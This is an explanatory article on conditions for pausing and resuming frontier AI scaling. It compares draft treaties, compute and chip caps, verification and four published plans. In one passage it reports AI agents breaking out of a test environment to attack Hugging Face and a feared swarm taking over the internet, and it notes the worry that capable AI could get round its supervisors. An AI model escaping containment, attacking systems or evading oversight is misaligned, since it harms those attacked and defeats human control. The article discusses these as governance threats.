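# International agreements and verification as conditions for resuming AI scaling

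## What it means to hold AI scaling and later resume it

Scaling artificial intelligence (AI) means making AI systems more capable by using more computing power and better methods to train and run them. A growing number of researchers, and lately some heads of AI companies, want to slow scaling or stop it temporarily because developers cannot yet reliably control what the most advanced systems do. Anyone who proposes a temporary stop must also say when it should end. Some proposals would end it only after states have made a binding agreement to limit AI development and can verify each other's compliance.

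A *hold* is a deliberate halt in raising the capability of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, while existing systems stay in use. A *resumption condition* is something that must be true before a hold ends or a limit goes up.

### Where capability comes from

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. The developer's computers repeatedly run examples or tasks through the model, score the results, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training text, and then by six. Training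 a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is roughly the amount of compute used to train some well-known models from 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

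An ordinary computer would take far too long to do that much arithmetic, so developers use AI chips, which do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. One of the best known, Nvidia's H100, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that during real training. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 475 years for the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run. Sixteen of them, which Scher and colleagues price at about $500,000 in 2025, would need 30 years. Five thousand would finish in about five weeks, if fast links let them keep exchanging updates to the weights. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same five thousand chips for more than nine years, so developers of the largest models buy many more. Scher and colleagues base their case for inspection on the fact that the chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier development takes thousands of them.

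A model's capability depends on training methods and data as well as computing power. Researchers keep improving both, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computation. A FLOP count therefore measures the computation used to train a model, but only loosely indicates how capable the model is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time an agreement took effect, a model trained at their proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP might be much more capable than one trained at that scale today. A hold that limited only training FLOP would slow the rise in capability without stopping it, so their draft also restricts some research. A count of training FLOP also leaves out inference, the computing used to run a finished model, and many models do better on hard problems when given more of it.

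AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so advances in AI have begun to contribute to further advances. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He thinks it has driven a drastic acceleration since about the summer of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, was more cautious in August 2026. It found good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, but much less evidence on how far this will speed up progress.

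### Holding, pacing and banning

People often use "pause", "slowdown" and "ban" interchangeably, but they are different policies, and only a pause needs resumption conditions in the full sense.

*Pacing* means slowing the rise of capability without stopping it. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares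 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the passage, calls the delay a pause. It is pacing by the definitions used here, because the company's other research continued.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the measures in Amodei's second essay would delay dangerous AI capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two or three days from the six-week training delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A stronger measure would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors. In the same modelling, this delays AI able to fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These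 are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that the date of a single training run matters less than what the rest of the laboratory does in the meantime.

IFP finds the term "pacing" vague and proposes a definition based on thresholds. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI. IFP accepts that AI capabilities might still grow much faster under this scheme than they do today.

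A hold is a stronger measure. Scher and colleagues want AI capabilities to stop advancing until the dangers can be addressed, which they say could take decades. Current AI would stay in use. They want to delay superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they would halt progress well before that point, while AI still cannot automate AI research.

A permanent ban has no resumption condition. Neither Scher and colleagues nor the best-known public call for a prohibition asks for a permanent ban, though headlines use the word "ban". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), for example, opens by explaining that the ban would last until the technology "can be deployed safely". In practice the distinction is less clear, because a hold amounts to a permanent ban if its condition can never be met. It also does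 little to restrain scaling if anyone can declare the condition met.

### Why stop at one level and not another

Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of more capable AI. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The time would go mainly into alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

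The argument is stronger if AI can do some of that work itself. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve our ability to keep AI safe but could not disempower humanity given the precautions in place. If such a range exists, it is the natural place for a hold, because stopping earlier gives up AI's help and stopping later may not be possible. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, relies on a similar idea. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, vast numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts would work on alignment before anyone built more capable AI.

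There is some evidence that AI has reached the lower edge of this range. IFP cites an open-ended project on an unsolved safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The gap is large, but it comes from one problem on which progress could be scored. Much of alignment is messier, and IFP warns that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones.

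The upper end of the range is harder to locate. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the range may be narrow. Carlsmith doubts that the period within this range would last long, or even that we can count on benefiting from it. Sceptics add that an AI clever enough to solve alignment could probably also get round the people supervising it.

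The idea may still be useful. AI that could not succeed in a rebellion might still do a large part of the alignment research, with people checking the rest, and better precautions raise the capability level at which a hold is safe. But the skills that speed up alignment research also speed up the development of more capable AI, and a hold at this level would have to allow the first while preventing the second. Scher and colleagues would rather stop before AI can automate research at all, because they think the alignment problem is too hard and the field too young to count on a quick solution.

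### Three kinds of condition for starting again

The conditions that people have proposed for ending a hold fall into three kinds.

Technical conditions require researchers to understand alignment well enough to build the next systems safely. Lifland would prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for a looser condition. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until "shared safety bars" exist.

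Societal conditions concern everyone outside the laboratories. The first is that society has adequate defences, such as computer security that withstands AI-assisted hacking or the means to stop an engineered virus. The second is consent, based on the principle that people should have a say in a change this large before it happens.

International conditions concern what other states do. They require a binding agreement and verification that gives a distrustful government enough evidence to judge whether the others are complying.

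Any of the three conditions can be met while another is not. Suppose one company met the technical condition by working out how to align a superintelligence, and the public was content for it to go ahead. A rival abroad could still skip the precautions to save time without anyone outside knowing. States could also have an excellent inspection system and still not know how to build the next model safely.

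The international condition also matters before any resumption, because without it a hold may not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the pause would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Amodei similarly puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary, would probably require other countries to slow down too. The discussion below focuses on international conditions, with technical and societal conditions as background.

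### Two public statements

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It doesn't mention a treaty, inspectors, or a body to decide when scientists have reached consensus. An undated count on the statement's page gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, reports that the signers include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. It also records the main complaint, that the statement doesn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, and the reply that the statement's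 value lies in showing how many people agree.

The second text, *Pacing the Frontier*, comes from inside the industry. Published on 28 July 2026, it asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It says this is needed because competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories employed by frontier AI companies, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

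The statement asks no company to slow down now. Its signers want to be able to have a pause, but "they don't want a pause", according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of them (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signers go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that survival depends on coordinating to slow down the race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, speaks only of a "possible need" for coordination.

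The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending a prohibition but provides no mechanisms for maintaining one. The employees ask for such mechanisms without committing anyone to use them. Because they don't ask for a stop, they don't need to say what would end one. Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 statement and offer their draft treaty as a description of what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

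## The argument for waiting, and four plans compared

Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project disagree about how long a slowdown should last and how strict it should be. They give much the same reasons for basing it on an international agreement:

1. While states or companies are racing, nobody can resume scaling safely.
2. If only one side holds back, its restraint is temporary, because the others catch up.
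3. Only an agreement that each side can check removes the race.
4. Scaling should therefore resume only once such an agreement exists.

All three premises need some qualification, and the conclusion also depends on how much waiting costs.

### Does racing make resumption unsafe?

Precautions take time, and a developer that takes them can lose its lead to competitors. Suppose a company is six months ahead and spends three extra months testing each new generation of its models. After two generations its lead is gone, and it must either test less or fall behind. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. A developer can see the danger and still believe that stopping alone would change nothing. They give the example of Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner to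 have much of a lead, or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk.

How much this matters depends on how long it takes to make models safe. If a few extra weeks per model were enough, a careful leader could take that time without losing its lead. Amodei comes closest to this view, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Lifland, who wants a slowdown of many years, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help.

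Amodei's figures support the premise more than his optimism suggests. He hopes for an extra year or two, which by his estimate would use up the whole American lead. This helps explain why he wants to slow down China as well as American companies.

American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies, and Congress could restrain the domestic competition without a treaty.

### How long can one side hold alone?

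Scher and colleagues estimate that a rival would need six months to reach today's frontier if the United States paused alone, and a couple of years if it paused jointly with China. They note that it is unclear how long anyone would then need to reach superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, it might therefore lose its lead well before the danger the pause was meant to postpone, or only shortly before.

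The speed at which rivals catch up can also change. Besides doing their own research, they can use distillation (training a model on a better one's outputs) or steal the better model's weights. In a post on 6 December 2026, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei proposes blocking these routes. He thinks export controls on chips, crackdowns on distillation and much better laboratory security would slow China enough for democracies to pace their own development. He also expects China to slow itself "a bit", because AI threatens the Chinese Communist Party politically, much as the country's technology industry did.

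A temporary pause might be worth having even if rivals caught up. Lifland wants one partly to "signal seriousness to China". A government that has already stopped, at some sacrifice, gives others a reason to believe it would keep a deal. But a rival could also prolong the talks and use the pause to catch up.

### Is an agreement the only way to end the race?

One alternative, Amodei's mix of controls and domestic regulation, would widen the gap between the leader and its rivals if it worked, so the leader could be more careful. But the rivals would still be competing, and the arrangement would last only as long as the controls did.

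Governments could also hold back in parallel without checking on each other, but then none could tell whether a rival had stopped or was cheating. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Finally, the AI Futures Project predicts that someone winning the race would lead either to extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power. Even if the winner's AI followed instructions, a tiny group of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

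The word "only" in the third premise is therefore too strong. Other measures can weaken a race and allow a shorter slowdown, but none looks like a good replacement for an agreement with verification when governments that distrust each other must hold back for many years. "Removes" is also too strong, since a country might stay outside the agreement, or join it and run a covert project. Scher and colleagues list both as ways their own plan could fail.

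### Sustaining a hold and making resumption safe

The argument for waiting conflates two purposes an agreement could serve. An agreement could sustain a hold by assuring each party that the others have stopped. It could also make it safe to resume scaling, by setting common limits and allowing enough time for precautions.

These purposes require different evidence, so a treaty that is adequate for maintaining a hold may not be adequate for ending it. During a hold, every large training run is a violation, so inspectors need to establish that there are none. Once scaling resumes, some large runs are legal, and inspectors have to judge whether each one stays within its limit and whether the developer took the precautions it promised. A violator would also start with more capable AI, which might shorten its breakout time, the time it needs to reach a dangerous capability.

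The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their restrictions go well beyond the inspections that would maintain them. They include:

- an alignment research field that has successfully solved alignment problems for years
- an established consensus about how well its methods work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

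World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The monitored project would be a new institution, which the halt does not require.

Timing is also a problem, because a hold that depends on an agreement needs something else to sustain it until the agreement exists, and negotiations can be slow. The first American and Soviet agreements to limit nuclear arms took two and a half years of talks, from November 1969 to May 1972. If a government with a six-month lead stopped scaling at the start of talks that long, it would have to slow its rivals, persuade them to stop provisionally, or accept losing its lead.

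Voluntary promises by companies offer little security in the meantime. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of a November statement criticising Anthropic cited this decision. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but Anthropic itself would make that judgement. In his December post he said that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally. This fits the second premise, since a company that stops alone mostly gives its place to others. It also means that a hold during negotiations would probably have to come from governments.

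### Four plans and their timetables

Four plans published between November 2025 and December 2026 handle this interval differently. Scher and colleagues propose a halt by agreement. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to keep scaling slowly. In December, Lifland, one of its co-authors, recommended pausing AI research and development first and negotiating afterwards. Amodei favours pacing, with global coordination as the last of three steps.

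| Plan | Before an agreement | Under an agreement | If there is no agreement, or it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt by agreement | Scaling continues while states build up trust and transparency | Frontier scaling stops, possibly for decades | Leaders weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of scaling again themselves |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The race continues until 2029 | Companies scale slowly and in the open, with a later hold and superintelligence in 2040 | Each side can destroy the other's computing power |
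| Pause, then negotiate | AI research and development stops as soon as possible | Either Plan A or a halt | Development resumes as slowly as possible without losing to China |
| Pacing | Democracies slow down without halting | Some negotiated restraint, or a pause if it is global and verifiable | Democracies keep pacing and try to preserve their lead |

The treaty comes first in the halt by agreement. Scher and colleagues recognise that governments are not ready to sign it, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. They still want the full agreement soon, partly because delay makes verification harder. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by running, inspectors must control how people use AI as well as how they train it. By then, more chips will have spread around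 the world, and states may have built secret facilities to house them.

The halt could last decades because of uncertainty about alignment. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would rather design a halt that can last much longer and let world leaders shorten it if researchers make faster progress.

Plan A starts later and never pauses scaling for as long. Its deal comes in 2029, only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. All AI research then becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The AI Futures Project argues that this openness would let governments see what is happening and enforce limits, and would make a secret lead harder to obtain. The pause in scaling comes later, once AIs match top human experts.

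The Plan A scenario uses the year 2029 because a detailed scenario needs dates. The AI Futures Project would like to see something like Plan A sooner, since it does not know how much time remains. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario gives America unusual foresight and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally. The scenario therefore shows how the policy might work under a very good American government, but not how likely the policy is to work. According to Astral Codex Ten, one purpose is to set a minimum standard, so that people can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good.

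Lifland's December plan could lead to Plan A or to the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues describe. It is the only one of the four plans that pauses development immediately, before there is a deal. The pause would provide more time and might help persuade China to negotiate.

Amodei's steps do not depend on a deal with China. Anthropic has committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps do not have to happen strictly in this order. In his November essay, Amodei adds principles for American legislation and welcomes a hotline with China for reporting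 AI incidents, but leaves the main work of pacing to democracies.

### What happens when an agreement fails

One co-author of *AI 2040*, speaking only for themselves, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international slowdown deal would dissolve or lose much of its force within five years. This estimate is very uncertain, but it matters a lot for plans that last decades. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be about 8–10%. A deal signed in 2029 would then have about a one-in-three chance of still working well in 2040, and a thirty-year halt would have a 5–8% chance of holding throughout. The risk might fall over time as governments came to rely on the agreement, or rise as computing became cheaper and violations easier.

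The same co-author prefers Plan A to a long halt mainly for this reason. If a deal will last only a limited number of years, researchers should use that time to study more capable AIs and get useful work from them, as long as the researchers are highly confident that each step is safe. When the deal ends, they will at least know more about alignment.

The danger of slow scaling under Plan A is that it also produces more capable AI. If the deal broke down after several years, the next race would start closer to superintelligence than if everyone had stopped at the beginning. Plan A is better than a long halt only if the additional alignment research outweighs that disadvantage. Nobody has good evidence about how to weigh the two, and the answer could depend on how capable AI is when scaling slows.

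Plan A is meant to discourage violations through what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each side could destroy the other's AI computing power, so a government that broke the deal could lose the chips it needed to race.

The parties to a halt could instead make any new race start slowly by destroying many of their chips, as some readers of *AI 2040* have suggested. Scher and colleagues consider a similar measure and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned both existing chips and the industry that makes them. Their own plan leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and because they think the agreement must be politically achievable. It therefore depends more on catching a violator quickly.

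The December plan has the clearest instructions for what to do if negotiations fail. Lifland would resume scaling only if they fail and the Chinese government "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may". The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China too. Someone would still have to decide that the talks had failed, and companies losing money during the pause would press for an early decision.

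Pacing loses the least if talks fail, because it doesn't depend on them. Its weakness is that the race continues, so developers get enough time only if democracies can keep a lead at least as long as the delay that safety requires.

### The cost of lost benefits

The most serious drawback of waiting is that people would go without the benefits of better AI in the meantime. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is even partly right, a halt of several decades would lead to many deaths that better AI could have prevented.

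Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But people could keep using today's AI, and the agreement would permit specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars. They weigh the remaining losses against a chance of human extinction that many experts put at around 10%.

Expected deaths give a rough measure of how long a halt could be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of a little over eight billion. A 10% chance of everyone dying equals about 800 million expected deaths, or thirteen years of deaths from all causes. If advanced AI would immediately prevent every death, and a halt would remove the whole risk, the halt would be worth up to thirteen years' delay on this measure. If AI would prevent only a third of deaths, the maximum would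 be about forty years. If the halt removed only half the risk, both maximums would be halved.

This calculation leaves out less deadly harms and benefits, as well as people not yet born, and including those people would favour a much longer delay. But it shows that the length of a halt matters even to someone who accepts the 10% figure. Slow scaling under Plan A would keep more of the benefits, but it would allow more capable AI to exist while the alignment problem is still unsolved.

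### The loss of a democratic lead

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The company says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks to their own innovation and American export controls, and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

This objection is strong against pausing alone but weaker against a verified agreement that also stops China, though Scher and colleagues concede that even their agreement would give up America's technological lead. They reply that the lead is worth less than it seems if nobody can control what the winner builds. If somebody can, they think that power over the technology might rest with between one and ten people, under little public oversight, even if a democratic country wins the race.

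The agreement carries political risks because it would centralise AI computing and track researchers, and governments could abuse both. Scher and colleagues think that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would reduce these risks, and that the risks are smaller than those of continuing as now.

Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also responds to worries about China by saying that there are other ways to restrain it and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. The December plan is riskier because it would give up some of this lead during negotiations that might fail.

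### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November, Amodei rejected a pause because of authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can build it safely. He has a financial interest, since Anthropic sold shares to the public that month, but his reasons still deserve an answer.

The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out. Amodei made that distinction a week later, writing that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two for safety and alignment. The other two reasons would still count against a very long pause, but he evidently does not think they rule out a shorter one.

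He put the chances of this happening at "very low", especially the chances of keeping a pause in place for long, but added that "we should try". Scher and colleagues likewise found that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and they designed their gradual approach to allow useful steps before then.

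Amodei and Lifland both want governments to seek a verified agreement with China, and neither assumes they will get one. Amodei would keep developing AI at a slower pace while governments pursue the agreement. Lifland would stop first, because a pause might make an agreement more likely. Neither has shown how the Chinese government would respond.

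## What the agreement would have to require of states

Amodei and Lifland both advise seeking a verified agreement with China. The most detailed text proposed so far is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles, most with a commentary. Each party promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop its development elsewhere.

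That promise would achieve little by itself, because a government could deny that its project was heading towards superintelligence. The draft therefore adds limits on computation, chips and research, which inspectors have some chance of checking. It would also have parties treat any unauthorised development above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose.

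### Caps on training

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training (further training after a model's main training).

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training, so they limit computation instead and set the threshold low to allow for error. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, in 2023, and the treaty would ban repeating its training run, which used more than ten times the permitted computation. There are precedents for setting a limit below what states already have, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States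 and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The approval rule for medium-sized runs is meant instead to help the parties detect forbidden research and judge whether the 10²⁴ FLOP cap is still low enough. A developer would give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model's behaviour worried them. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Tests on the finished models would show how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, which the parties would need to know to decide when to lower the cap.

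The post-training cap mainly concerns models that already exist. If parties limited only new models, a company could keep improving an existing one. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers of many had published the weights, and no treaty can recall those copies.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the 10²⁴ cap. Developers would be tempted to present a general-purpose model as a medical one to qualify, so the United States and China could each veto any exception.

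### Chips only in monitored sites

Inspectors can't enforce a cap on training if they don't know where the chips are. The draft therefore allows groups of more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, only at declared sites that are open to inspection. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

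Someone running 16 H100s at home, at 40% of their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, a fifth of the upper cap. At that rate, reaching the cap would take five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

The rule on chips does not fully enforce the lower thresholds. In this example, the owner would pass 10²² FLOP, which requires prior approval, after 18 days. Someone who used the chips to improve an existing model would exceed the post-training cap after six months. Inspectors would not be monitoring the chips in either case. Scher and colleagues accept that people could secretly pass the lowest threshold, because they think training on this scale probably poses little risk. If the risk proved greater, they would let the technical body lower the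 chip limit, for example to eight.

Larger groups are much more dangerous. The table gives the times that Scher and colleagues calculate, using their faster assumptions.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

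With 10,000 hidden chips, a violator could finish an illegal run before a foreign government had decided whether to ask questions. A violator could also split chips into small groups. Five groups of 16 chips, working together for a year at the slower rate in the example, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore counts separate chips as one group if fast links connect them or they work on the same job.

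States would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find their larger groups of chips, list them and move them to declared sites. They would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

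New chips would have to be tracked too, or the list would soon be out of date. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to its declared site, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, could also limit yearly production, because a large stock of chips shortens breakout time. Much of this depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Many governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would be hard for it to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

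### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after about a year and a half a one-year training run on the 16 chips in the example could produce a model as capable as today's methods allow at the full 10²⁴ FLOP cap. After four years, training such a model would take about 10²² FLOP, roughly the level below which nobody needs approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

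The draft therefore restricts research on four subjects:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- training that is spread over many sites or designed to evade the caps
- the manufacture of AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

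Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is normally a bad idea. The boundary between banned and permitted research would be hard to draw, since a better way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. Violations would also be hard to find. A large project needs many chips and people, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

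The plan for checking compliance relies on few people having the right skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies had about 5,000 researchers in 2025, of whom perhaps hundreds were critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of them, keep track of where they worked and protect those who reported violations.

AI has made interviewing staff a less reliable way to verify a research ban. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think that simply running the models of the time would obviously do much to advance superintelligence. Now that AI helps with AI research, a company could keep its human researchers on permitted work while thousands of copies of an existing model looked for better training methods. The research ban would cover this, but inspectors who interviewed only the staff might miss it. An agreement signed now would probably need explicit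 limits on using AI for restricted research and some way to check what work the models were doing.

### A council of two and a technical body

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would set policy, approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites and appoint the head of the technical body. Every decision would need all members' consent, so neither country could loosen the limits without the other. Most other parties would have obligations under the treaty but no vote on the council.

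The technical body would collect declarations, coordinate inspections, test models and keep the list of approved methods. Its head could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Without such a body, states would have to renegotiate the thresholds every time someone found a more efficient way to train AI.

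*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training caps but different institutions. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A majority can make most decisions. A medium-sized training run may go ahead if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline.

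More states might regard a council of 15 as legitimate, and no single member could block its decisions. But a majority could outvote the United States or China on rules for its own AI industry, which would make both less likely to join. The council of two fits the present distribution of power better, but it would mean asking every other country to accept rules made by two rivals.

### A lighter treaty

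*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let development continue unless auditors found a serious problem. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it at intervals during training, with some access to the model's inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

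Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. This treaty has no fixed ban on large training runs and no limits on research. It provides for inspections and for tracking the chip trade, but it doesn't require states to gather their chips in monitored sites.

Governments might accept these terms more readily, and the public would lose fewer of the benefits of AI. But the treaty relies heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. They quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology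 questions very well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A government that wanted to continue development could therefore dispute almost any alarming result.

National loyalty could make this worse. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, so each government would have to trust the others' findings. Scholefield and colleagues suggest requiring developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. This would put more of the burden of proof on the developer, but someone would still have to judge the argument.

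There is also no consensus on where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and leave the choice to the institutes.

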